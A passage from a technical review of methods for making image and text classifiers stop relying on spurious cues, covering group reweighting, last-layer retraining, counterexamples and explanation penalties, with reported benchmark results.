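In practice, as Delzer and Bender explain, the algorithm trains on all the groups at every step and gives more weight to those whose loss has been high. This is more stable than training on a single group each time. But if the network has memorised the smallest group, that group's training loss is low and Group DRO has nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined Group DRO with a strong penalty on large weights and stopped training early. Because networks tend to generalise worse on small groups, they also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant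 the developer chooses. With C = 1, this adds 0.13 for a group of 56 images and 0.02 for a group of 3,498.

Group DRO needs the spurious feature labelled on every training and validation example, and it can't be used when a group is empty. It can also be slow. When Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that had already gone through standard training, it often took several hundred more passes through the data, and sometimes more than a thousand.

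### Refitting only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), which needs group labels only on a small separate dataset. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the full, unbalanced data with standard training.
2. Freeze every layer except the last. The frozen layers turn each image x into a list of numbers z₁(x), z₂(x), and so on, and the last layer computes a class score as a weighted sum, Σ wⱼzⱼ(x).
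3. Take a set of held-out images with group labels. Keep all the images from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Discard the old weights wⱼ and fit new ones on this balanced set, with a penalty that pushes many of them to exactly zero.
5. Repeat the last two steps with different random draws, ten times in all, and average the weights.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) uses a copy of Waterbirds whose held-out set has 372 waterbirds and 827 landbirds, with half of each on water. Balancing the four groups leaves 186 images in each, or 744 in total. This requires background labels for the 1,199 held-out images, but not for the 4,795 training images.

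The table shows the worst-group accuracy that Kirichenko and colleagues report on four benchmarks, with average accuracy in brackets where they give it. The two text tasks are MultiNLI, where the classifier predicts whether one sentence follows from another, and CivilComments, where it predicts whether an online comment is toxic.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Standard training | Subsetting | Group DRO | DFR |
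|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% (98.1%) | 89.1% | 91.4% (93.5%) | 92.9% (94.2%) |
| Celebrity faces | Gender | 46.9% (95.3%) | 85.6% | 88.9% (92.9%) | 88.3% (91.3%) |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 65.9% (82.8%) | 68.9% | 77.7% (81.4%) | 74.7% (82.1%) |
| CivilComments | Mentions of demographic groups | 55.6% (92.1%) | – | 69.9% (88.9%) | 70.1% (87.2%) |

DFR comes within three points of Group DRO on every task while using far fewer group labels. Small differences between methods don't mean much, because even the baseline varies between papers. Standard training on Waterbirds scored 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' paper, 66.4% in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024), and 72.9% in Le and colleagues' paper.

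DFR changes only the last layer, so the frozen layers must already have represented the birds well. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by testing their networks on birds against grey backgrounds. The network with 73.8% worst-group accuracy on ordinary images scored 93.7% on these. Another network, trained on data in which the background always matched the bird, scored 38.4% on ordinary images and 94% on grey ones. Both networks had learned the intended feature through standard training but gave it too little weight relative to the background. This is encouraging for repairs inside the model, because they can only preserve intended information that the network has already learned.

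Networks don't always learn the intended feature this well from standard training. The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, although Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on other tasks without pretraining. In one of these tasks, the top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was a simple spurious feature, and the bottom half showed a harder intended feature. When the top digit always matched the label, the networks relied on it entirely and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Retraining the last layer still gave high accuracy if the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or a truck.

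Refitting the last layer can achieve less than retraining the whole network. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on an object's texture more than its shape. On images where the two conflicted, a standard network followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on pictures without the original textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with the refitted layer and to 60.3% with the fully retrained network.

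Hill and colleagues investigated why refitting helps, since earlier work had reported gains even with unbalanced held-out data. Refitting did not improve on standard training when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, but it helped greatly when the held-out set was better balanced. The benefit evidently comes from the balanced data, and freezing the other layers mainly saves computation and labels.

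### What the refitted classifier still uses

Le and colleagues tested DFR on skin lesions, using the coloured patches described in the previous section. Their training set had 1,914 malignant images, none with a patch, and 14,445 benign ones, 46% of them with a patch. DFR needs images from all four groups, so they pasted patches onto some malignant images in the held-out and test sets. The balanced set had 240 images, 60 per group.

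| Group | Standard training | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch pasted on | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues emphasise the rise in accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8% on the group that was originally worst. But after DFR, benign lesions without a patch were the worst group, so worst-group accuracy as defined in the first section rose only to 77.7%. The refitted classifier was 18 points more accurate on benign lesions with a patch than on those without one.

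To find out why, Le and colleagues examined individual features in the frozen layers. DFR set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, including those for features that responded only to patches. It kept features that responded only to lesions, but also some that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. The last layer can only scale such a mixed feature as a whole. Le and colleagues conclude that the classifier remains susceptible to the spurious feature. This part of their evidence consists of heatmaps for selected images, and they acknowledge that the heatmaps may be inaccurate.

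Much of the improvement seems to have had little to do with patches. Standard training was equally poor on malignant lesions with and without patches. Its training data contained more than seven benign images for every malignant one, so balancing the classes would likely make the classifier predict "malignant" more often. On images without patches, accuracy rose by 21 points for malignant lesions and fell by 17 for benign ones, and the mean of the two rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%.

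The refitted classifier did best on malignant lesions with patches, which is also odd, because a classifier that treated patches as a sign of a harmless mole would do badly there. Every malignant image with a patch was edited, so the new last layer may have learned to recognise the editing, in which case the repair replaced one spurious feature with another.

The balanced set can also be too small. In most of Delzer and Bender's experiments, the smallest groups had only eight training images, so the balanced set had 32. On a synthetic task with coloured squares, DFR raised the mean of the four group accuracies from 51.1% to 52.1%. On images of ovarian follicles, with 93 images per group, it raised the mean from 72.5% to 82.7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DFR because Delzer and Bender refitted the last layer on images from the original training set, to give every method the same data.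 In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so there was almost no error left to learn from. They acknowledge that held-out images would probably have worked better.

### When the groups have no labels

If nobody has labelled the groups, an algorithm can try to guess which examples are the exceptions. These are often the ones that a network gets wrong after standard training. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which Hill and colleagues describe, also refits the last layer but gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

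exp(−γp),

where p is the probability the original network gave to the correct label and γ controls how strongly the method favours hard examples. (It also adjusts for the size of each class.) With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one with p = 0.95. Ghaznavi and colleagues instead take equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss examples from each class and refit the last layer on those.

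In their comparison, AFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% on Waterbirds and 82.0% on celebrity faces, and their own method reached 88.4% and 85.3%. DFR, which uses group labels, reached 92.9% and 88.3%. The two methods that guess the groups scored 2.5 to 6.3 points lower than DFR on these benchmarks.

Mislabelled examples are a further difficulty. A network tends to get them "wrong", just as it does the real exceptions to a spurious correlation, so an algorithm can confuse the two. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes an existing remedy that corrects suspicious labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours inside the network, then refits the last layer. The paper still uses Group DRO and DFR as baselines.

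Many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose their settings. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that every method in its comparison used group information to select the final model. Ghaznavi and colleagues avoid this by using an algorithm to divide the validation data into subsets with different group proportions, then choosing the settings that perform best on the worst subset. Their method works only if the spurious feature visibly affects the network's outputs.

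Ghaznavi and colleagues also tested what happens when only one of two spurious features has labels. The features were the style and colour of a picture placed below the object to be classified. When they balanced the data by style alone, DFR left the classifier relying on colour, and worst-group accuracy was far lower than when DFR had labels for both features. Their own method, without any group labels, did better than DFR with style labels.

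Labelling more features divides the data into more groups. Two classes and three yes-or-no features make 16 groups, and some of them may contain few images or none. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) lists this among the main limitations of methods like DFR. It adds that upweighting a tiny group can't make its few images represent the group's full variety.

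### Adding counterexamples

When a group is empty, the developer has to find or make examples for it. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, tested how many examples are needed, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They first trained a network normally, then continued training with a faint 4×4-pixel patch in the corner of every automobile. To measure reliance on the patch, they added it to 9,000 test images of other classes. This changed the network's prediction for 33.5% of the images, compared with 1.2% before it had seen any patches. After training with the patch, the network also recognised only 48.3% of automobiles without it.

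Zhang and colleagues then trained the network further on 10, 50 or 200 correction images. About half showed other classes with the patch added and kept their true labels, and the rest showed automobiles without the patch. For comparison, they repeated the training with the same images and labels but no patches. The table shows how often the patch still changed the prediction afterwards.

| Correction images | With patched counterexamples | Same images, no patches |
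|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.198 | 0.247 |
| 50 | 0.101 | 0.248 |
| 200 | 0.058 | 0.257 |

With 50 images, accuracy on automobiles rose to 80.5%. Further training on unpatched images also reduced reliance on the patch, but using more of them did not help further. Each increase in the number of patched counterexamples did help, though even 200 did not bring the network down to the original 0.012. Networks that had never learned to use the patch lost at most one percentage point of overall accuracy from the same updates.

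These budgets include only the correction images. Each update also replayed 5,000 images in each of its five passes through the data, so a developer would also need suitable older data. Zhang and colleagues had planted the patch themselves and could reproduce it exactly, which a developer could not do with a hospital's imaging style.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation makes counterexamples without anyone having to specify the spurious feature beforehand. A generative model alters a training image just enough to change the classifier's answer. An expert then judges whether the altered image belongs to the new class. If it doesn't, the classifier has responded to something irrelevant, and the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. This can work even when the spurious feature matches the label perfectly.

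In Delzer and Bender's comparison, this method had the highest mean group accuracy in six of nine tests. On a task where the opacity of a watermark predicted whether a person was smiling, it raised worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 51.2%. But in one of two tests on tissue slides from two hospitals, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Bender helped develop the method. The "expert" in these tests was another network trained on balanced data that a developer with this problem would not have. A human expert would have had to judge four altered versions of every training and validation image, or about 4,000 images for a dataset of 1,000.

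## Penalising a model for relying on marked inputs

An explanation penalty is an alternative to finding or making counterexamples. It uses the existing training examples together with annotation masks.

Ross and colleagues gave the idea the form that most later work builds on. Their mask is a table of zeros and ones in which A_nd is 1 if the classifier should ignore element d of example n. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

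L = Σₙ Σₖ −y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

y_nk is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of that class, and the θᵢ are the network's weights. The first term is the ordinary classification loss, and the third is the usual penalty on large weights. The second term is the explanation penalty. It sums the log probabilities over the classes, takes the gradient of that sum with respect to the input, and squares the gradient at the marked elements. Examples without a mask add nothing to this term, so a developer can mask only part of the dataset.

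The penalty discourages the model from using marked features without forbidding it. Ross and colleagues preferred this to deleting the features because people may mark them imprecisely.

They could also have rewarded large gradients on the relevant elements. They decided against this because a good classifier often has small gradients even on relevant inputs when an example is far from the class boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared the two strategies on small pictures of clothing with a misleading square in one corner. Standard training scored 58.3% on test images, a method that rewards attention to the relevant region scored 58.2%, and the gradient penalty scored 89.4%. The reward method did much better on handwritten digits (96.6%). It also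 gained 21 points on the clothing when the masks were incomplete, so its failure there may partly reflect poor tuning.

Validation data that contain the same cue are unreliable for choosing λ₁, so Ross and colleagues recommend raising it until the first two terms are about equal. In their tests, a λ₁ that was off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger one outweighed the ordinary loss and reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

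### A two-feature example

Suppose a classifier computes the probability of pneumonia as p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where σ is the logistic function, x₁ measures the cloudiness of the lungs and x₂ the brightness of a tag. In an ambiguous training set where x₁ and x₂ are always equal, only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the predictions. Weights of 1 and 2 therefore give the same ordinary loss as weights of 3 and 0. The penalty on large weights is lower for the first pair (1² + 2² = 5) than for the second (3² + 0² = 9).

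The explanation penalty favours the second pair. The tag's weight affects the two log probabilities as follows:

∂ log p / ∂x₂ = (1 − p)w₂ and ∂ log(1 − p) / ∂x₂ = −p·w₂,

and their sum is (1 − 2p)w₂. With p = 0.9 and w₂ = 2 this is −1.6, so the squared term is 2.56. With w₂ = 0 it is zero.

The gradient of the probability is p(1 − p)w₂, which is 0.18 here, or 0.03 when squared. This gradient shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident, even if the classifier still relies on the tag. At p = 0.99 it is 0.02, while the summed form has grown in magnitude to −1.96. Since training makes the classifier confident about most examples, a penalty on the probability gradient would soon have little effect. Ross and colleagues found that penalising log probabilities worked best in practice.

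The summed form is zero at p = 0.5, whatever the value of w₂. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making predictions less certain as well as by ignoring the tag. The ordinary loss discourages uncertain predictions, but the penalty could outweigh it if λ₁ is very large.

The ordinary loss for a pneumonia scan with p = 0.9 is 0.105, so a λ₁ of about 0.04 would balance the two terms in this example. Ross and colleagues set λ₁ to 1,000 in most of their experiments because the gradients in their networks were far smaller. The right value depends on the scale of the inputs and on the network, so a developer can't just copy it from another task.

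### Experiments with planted cues

On the toy colour images from the first section, the penalty switched the network from the corner rule to the top-row rule, but the network used a mixture of both over a wide range of intermediate settings. A developer who supplies too few masks or sets λ₁ too low may get this kind of partial repair.

Masks also reduced the amount of data the network needed. When Ross and colleagues marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks.

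For a second test, they joined measurements of two iris species to measurements of benign and malignant breast tumours, so that each species was always paired with the same diagnosis. Without a penalty, the network averaged 92% accuracy on test data, but 81% when they removed the four iris measurements. Networks penalised for relying on those measurements had almost the same accuracy with and without them.

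The third dataset, Decoy MNIST, consists of handwritten digits with a grey square in a randomly chosen corner. In the training images, the square's shade depends on the digit, from white for 0 to nearly black for 9, but in the test images it is random. A network trained on plain digits reached 96% accuracy on plain test digits, while one trained on the decoy images reached 55% on the decoy test set. Adding the penalty restored accuracy to the level reached on plain digits.

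The squares were easy targets, though, since they never overlapped the digits and the masks marked them exactly in every image.

### Searching for other rules without masks

Ross and colleagues also proposed a procedure for cases in which nobody knows what to mask, which they call "find-another-explanation":

1. Train a network without masks.
2. In each training example, mark the input elements whose gradient is at least a chosen fraction (often 0.67) of the largest one.
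3. Train a new network with a penalty on the marked elements, so that it has to find another rule.
4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the masks and repeat until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

An expert then inspects the networks and chooses the one with the best reasons for its predictions. On the toy images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy explanations and low accuracy, because no other rule was available. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy for plain digits, although in the last round some explanations pointed to the grey squares again.

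The procedure fails if the first network uses several features at once. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, gives an example with two inputs that are both positive for one class and both negative for the other. Either input would be enough to tell the classes apart, but the first network used both. The procedure then marked both, which left the second network with nothing to rely on. Ross's solution is to train the networks at the same time and penalise the similarity of their gradients v and w:

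sim(v, w) = (v·w)² / ((v·v)(w·w) + 10⁻⁶).

This term is close to zero when the gradients are at right angles, and in the example it produced one network for each input. Lee and colleagues' method also trains several classifiers to differ, but it needs unlabelled images in which the features do not always occur together, whereas Ross's version needs only the training set. With either method, someone still has to decide which rule is intended.

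### Penalising groups of inputs

Later methods replace the input gradient with other explanations, partly to save memory. Minimising a penalty on gradients requires computing the gradient of a gradient, which more than doubles the memory required, according to *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019). Another reason is that a gradient treats each pixel separately, while many cues involve several pixels together.

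Their method, contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), starts with a group of inputs S, such as the pixels of a coloured patch. It splits the output of every layer into a part β that comes from the group and a part γ that contains everything else. At the last layer the two parts add up to the class score:

g(x) = β(x) + γ(x).

CDEP penalises the distance between β, the marked group's contribution to the output, and a target value. The target is zero if the group should not matter. CDEP computes β during the forward pass, so it needs little extra memory. Developers can also freeze the early layers and train only the last ones, which makes CDEP much faster than gradient penalties.

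Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on the coloured patches in the ISIC skin photographs. The table shows the AUC on test images.

| Training | Images without patches | All images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Standard, after discarding images with patches | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Discarding the images with patches, without any penalty, came within 0.01 of CDEP's score. The test images include no malignant lesion with a patch, so the experiment could not show whether CDEP prevents the most dangerous error, calling a malignant lesion benign because it has a patch. The gradient penalty may have done badly partly because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to train with small batches and prevented a wide search for good settings.

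CDEP had a clearer advantage on digits whose colour predicted the label in training but was inverted in testing. It scored 31.0%, compared with 0.2% for both standard training and the gradient penalty, and 10% for guessing. A single pixel shows colour but not shape, so Rieger and colleagues penalised the contribution of individual pixels and left the network free to use groups of them. They acknowledge that converting the images to greyscale would have solved the problem easily. They also planted "he" and "she" as cues in film reviews, and CDEP raised accuracy on reviews containing those words from 64.2% to 78.0%.

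Friedrich and colleagues found that CDEP raised test accuracy on the decoy digits almost as much with arbitrary masks (17.8 points) as with correct ones (18.2 points). The gradient penalty raised it by 19.9 points with correct masks but only 3.3 with arbitrary ones. This suggests that most of CDEP's benefit on this task doesn't come from the information in the masks.

### Penalising the gradient nearby

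Because a gradient covers only tiny changes, a network can satisfy the penalty and still respond strongly to a larger change in the tag. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) therefore penalises the largest gradient it can find when the marked elements vary within a set range:

λ max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all changes ξ with ‖ξ‖ < ε.

The mask m restricts both the changes and the penalty to the marked elements. (Heo and colleagues instead train the network to keep its prediction stable when those elements change.) Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so the paper tests three approximations: trying random changes, searching step by step for the worst change, and computing an upper bound. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

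| Dataset | Standard training | Gradient penalty | Random changes | Search | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.9% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Film reviews with a planted cue | 0.1% | 64.7% | 74.0% | 83.0% | – |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 51.7% | 63.0% | 78.2% | 66.7% | 71.5% |
| Plant images | 52.5% | 64.8% | 66.5% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

All three approximations did better than the original penalty on every dataset, but none was best on all of them. Some results varied widely between runs. On the plant images, the original penalty had a standard deviation above 20 points.

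The skin lesion result helps explain why the gradient penalty did so badly in Rieger and colleagues' test. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points but lowered the average over groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. The paper attributes this to the network becoming insensitive to the lesions as well as the patches.

### Putting a person in the training loop

The methods so far assume that the masks exist before training starts. In explanatory interactive learning, the developer trains a network first and a person then corrects its explanations. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes a loop in which the person sees an example, the network's prediction and a heatmap. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the heatmap highlights an irrelevant part of the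 input, the person marks that part. The network then trains on the correction before the person sees the next example.

A correction can be used as a mask for an explanation penalty or to create new training data. To create the data, the software copies the image, replaces the marked part with random values and keeps the label. Since the label stays the same while the marked part varies, the network learns to ignore that part. This method also works for classifiers without gradients.

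When the masks are complete, a gradient penalty can work as well as adding altered images to the training data. On clothing images with decoy squares, accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy of each image, and 85% with three. The gradient penalty also reached 85%.

The penalty does better than altered copies when masks are scarce or incomplete. Friedrich and colleagues found that the penalty needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the decoy squares, while altered copies needed considerably more. When masks covered only part of each square, the penalty raised accuracy on decoy digits by 19.6 points, compared with 6.7 for altered copies. The copies still contained the rest of the square, so the network kept learning the cue from them.

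Schramowski and colleagues also applied the method to a real problem, detecting a fungal disease in sugar beet. They photographed discs of leaf tissue lying on a nutrient gel, using a camera that records many wavelengths. A network told infected discs from healthy ones with 99% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. This seemed too good for such a difficult task, and heatmaps showed that the network identified infected samples by the gel, which reflected light differently under infected leaves.

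A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, so the researchers masked it in every image and retrained the network with a gradient penalty. Accuracy on the original test images fell to 95%, and the heatmaps now highlighted the leaf, often at the disease spots. The researchers then tested both networks on images whose backgrounds had been replaced with a uniform colour. With the average background colour, the original network scored 81% and the retrained one 87%. With the average colour of the whole image, the original scored 50% and the retrained one 82%.

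With ordinary colour photographs, they couldn't make the network fully ignore the background gel at any setting they tried. The network given extra wavelengths lost less performance when it stopped using the gel, because those wavelengths carried information about the disease that colour photographs lack. A penalty can stop a network from relying on a feature, but the network can only switch to a better one if the data contain it.

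Removing one cue can also expose another. When Friedrich and colleagues penalised the patches on skin photographs, the heatmaps began to highlight the dark corners in some images. A person who notices the new cue can mark it in the next round of the loop. None of the six methods they compared raised test accuracy on the skin dataset above the 88.4% from standard training.

### When the cue and the object overlap

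A pixel mask cannot separate a digit from its colour. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) shows a heatmap for a network that mistook a 0 for a 9 because of the digit's colour. The heatmap correctly highlights the digit but does not show which property of the digit misled the network.

CLEVR-Hans3 is a dataset of computer-generated scenes built to study this problem. Scenes in the first of its three classes contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in training but can be any colour in the test scenes. A standard image network scored 70.3% on the test scenes. Training it to focus on the relevant objects raised this only to 70.8%, because the grey cube is one of those objects and the network could still rely on its colour.

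Stammer and colleagues then used a model with two parts. The first part turns a scene into a table of objects with their shape, size, colour and material, and the second predicts the class from the table. An explanation of the second part shows which entries mattered, so a person can mark "grey" without marking "cube". The model scored 81.7% without corrections and 91.3% with a penalty based on the true rule for each class.

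A person who knows those rules hardly needs to learn them from data. A second experiment is closer to practice because it used a single correction, that the colour grey should never matter. This rule replaced thousands of masks and raised accuracy on the first class, the one with the cue, from 53.0% to 83.5%. But overall accuracy rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the three classes are the same size, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%.

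The approach also depends on the table. Stammer and colleagues pretrained the first part on scenes with labelled objects, which a developer working with medical images would seldom have.

### The cost of masks

Schramowski and colleagues list annotation time among the main limitations of their method, and note that even scientific experts don't always know the right reasons for a prediction. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* reports that its new penalties worked on decoy datasets with masks on only 20% of the training examples, and concludes that the quality of the masks matters more than their number.

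Rieger and colleagues created masks for the patches in the skin photographs by dividing each image into regions of similar colour and marking those that differed strongly from typical white skin. This required no manual drawing, but it suits only bright patches on light skin, and the developer has to know about the patches beforehand.

Many image datasets already come with masks that outline the objects, usually checked by people, and *CAMAL* (2026) uses these to correct the regions that a network attends to. Software can draw masks for other datasets, but *From Attribution to Action* (2025) finds that those from ready-made segmentation models can be imprecise enough to make the classifier worse. The paper instead trains a second network, alongside the classifier, to produce better masks. If that network learns only from the same labels as the classifier and the training set is ambiguous,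 nothing in its training leads it to exclude the spurious feature.

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) automates the whole process for ImageNet classifiers. A language model lists visual concepts for each class, such as "wings" and "long beak" for a bird, and a segmentation model produces masks of them in the images. Further training increases the relevance of pixels inside the masks and reduces the relevance of those outside, while a third loss term keeps predictions close to the original model's. The method used 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes, and no manual masks.

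Averaged over four networks, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that standard classifiers get wrong. It rose by 8.0 points on classes not among the 500, so the networks had not just memorised where to look in particular classes. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs rose by less than half a point. In a test with one network, the concept masks raised accuracy by 10 points and outlines of whole objects raised it by 8.

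The same study offers some support for Ross and colleagues' decision to shrink irrelevant gradients. Removing the term that reduces relevance outside the masks lowered the ImageNet-A score by about five points, while removing the term that increases relevance inside them did not lower it. But both terms helped on drawings and other artistic images.

This kind of automation leaves the judgement about purpose to a language model. Elisha and colleagues see it as an advantage that their masks can include useful context. Their example is water, which can help to identify a duck, but water is the spurious feature in the Waterbirds dataset. A developer who wants to remove a particular cue therefore still has to check that the automatic masks exclude it.

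Penalties can also work without masks. Delzer and Bender tested RR-ClArC, which penalises the network's sensitivity to a concept activation vector and so needs examples with and without the cue instead. It usually ranked second in their comparison, behind counterfactual knowledge distillation. The main difficulty was choosing the penalty's weight from a range between 0.1 and 10 million.

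## Testing whether the penalty changed the model

After a network is trained with an explanation penalty, a heatmap that no longer highlights the tag is weak evidence that the network has stopped using it, because training changed the explanation directly. The network may still use the tag on inputs that differ slightly from the training examples. Even a real improvement on data that separates the tag from the class may come from a side effect of the penalty, in which case the masks didn't help.

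### Flat at the training points, steep between them

An invented function shows how completely a gradient penalty can fail. Let *t* be the brightness of a tag, 0 on scans without one and 1 on scans with one, and suppose that a classifier's pneumonia score includes the term

g(t) = 3t² − 2t³.

The term's derivative with respect to the tag's brightness t is 6t − 6t², which is zero at both t = 0 and t = 1. Every training scan has one of those two values, so the penalty that Ross and colleagues proposed is zero for the tag. Yet adding a tag raises the term from 0 to 1. The term changes only at brightness levels between 0 and 1, which no training scan has, and its slope reaches 1.5 at t = 0.5.

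Heo and colleagues produced the same failure in a small neural network. They trained it to separate two classes of points in a plane and marked the vertical coordinate as irrelevant, so a network that didn't use that coordinate would have a vertical boundary. With the gradient penalty alone, the boundary was nearly vertical at every training point but curved elsewhere. It straightened only when they also strongly penalized large weights, which makes the whole function smoother.

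They explain this with a theorem about Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. How quickly these functions can vary depends on a length scale θᵢ for each input. The correlation between the function's values at two points x and x̃ is

k(x, x̃) = exp(−½ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² / θᵢ²),

so a large θᵢ means that the function changes slowly along input i. Heo and colleagues give 1/θᵢ² a Gamma distribution with mean α/β, and require the derivative with respect to the irrelevant input x₂ to be exactly zero at every training point. Even then, when x₂ moves by δ, the change in the function has a lower bound proportional to

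2δα/β,

multiplied by a term that depends on the position of the point. The only way to make this small is to make α/β small, which means allowing only very smooth functions. The proof uses approximations, including that δ is much smaller than the distance to any training point, so it supports the general conclusion better than the exact formula.

Smoothing the function along x₂ alone would solve the problem, but neural networks have no separate length scale for each input, and a penalty on large weights weakens the response to the lungs as well as to the tag.

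The sugar beet images, where the spurious feature is the background behind the leaf, show the same pattern in real data. Heo and colleagues added random noise to the backgrounds and measured accuracy on the worse of the two classes. With weak noise, a network trained with the gradient penalty scored 66.1%, close to the 67.2% of a network that had also trained on altered backgrounds. With the strongest noise, the first network scored 34.8% and the second 50.8%. The penalty therefore gave much less protection when the backgrounds were further from those in the training images.

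Gradients are also easy to manipulate. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* cites a 2019 finding by Dombrowski and others that popular explanation methods can give opposite importance scores to visually indistinguishable inputs, even when the prediction stays the same. The paper also calculates how widely the gradient at the masked pixels could vary when those pixels change slightly. On skin images with a coloured patch added to the corner, the average range was 6,742 after standard training, 5,763 after training with the gradient penalty, and 1.3 after training on an upper bound for the gradient. The last method has an advantage on this measure because it trains on nearly the same quantity, but the comparison still shows that the gradient penalty did little to control the gradient away from the training images.

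*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) trains networks with certified limits on how far an explanation can shift. In one experiment, the researchers corrupted some labels to make the networks biased, then checked whether the gradients revealed the use of sensitive features. The gradients revealed it much more readily in the networks trained with certified limits. This kind of training makes bias easier to detect in a heatmap but doesn't remove it.

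### Training on altered inputs

Heo and colleagues propose to change the marked inputs during training and require the network to keep giving the right answer. For each example with mask m, training minimises

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ max ℓ(f(x + m ⊙ ε), y), over all changes ε of at most κ per element.

They approximate the maximum in three ways: averaging over random noise, searching step by step for the most damaging change (an adversarial perturbation), and calculating the worst scores that any permitted change could produce. The third, interval bound propagation, passes a lower and an upper limit for every pixel through the network. On the skin images, it took 2.2 times as long as standard training, compared with 2.3 times for the gradient penalty and 4.9 times for the adversarial search. However, it works well only on small networks.

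A second theorem gives an upper limit on how much the function can change along the irrelevant input:

|f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂)| ≤ 2C · (α/β) · δ_max · f_max,

where δ_max is the largest change in x₂ and f_max the largest value of the function. C measures the gaps in the training. It is the greatest distance, along x₂, from any possible input to the nearest one on which the loss is already low. If training covers every brightness of the tag, C is zero and the tag can't matter. A developer can therefore tighten the limit by covering more altered inputs, without smoothing the function.

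Covering them becomes difficult when the spurious feature occupies many inputs. Heo and colleagues demonstrate this with a linear model that has D irrelevant inputs, each an exact copy of the label y, and one relevant input equal to y plus noise of variance 1/K. They train it with random noise of variance 1 on the irrelevant inputs. The relevant input then receives the weight

K / (K + D),

and each copy receives 1/(K + D). With D = 100 and K = 10, the relevant input gets 10/110, or about 0.09, while the copies together get 0.91. With a single copy the result is reversed, and the relevant input gets 10/11.

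This happens because independent noise averages out. One noisy copy has variance 1, so it is a worse guide to the label than the relevant input, which has variance 0.1. But the mean of 100 noisy copies has a variance of only 0.01. Raising the noise variance to 100 would bring the relevant input back to 0.91, though noise that strong may make a real network hard to train. The proof covers only random noise. A perfect search for the worst change would shift all the copies in the same direction, so the shifts would not average out, but the search is unlikely to be perfect in a large image.

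Every pixel of a tag or a coloured background carries the same information. A gradient penalty handles this redundancy better because it acts directly on the response to each pixel. The two methods therefore have complementary weaknesses, and Heo and colleagues also tested them together.

### Results on three datasets

The table gives the worst-group accuracy they report, averaged over three runs.

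| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plant | Skin lesions (ISIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Group DRO | 28.1% | 58.0% | 58.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| CDEP | 10.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Adversarial perturbation | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Interval bounds | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
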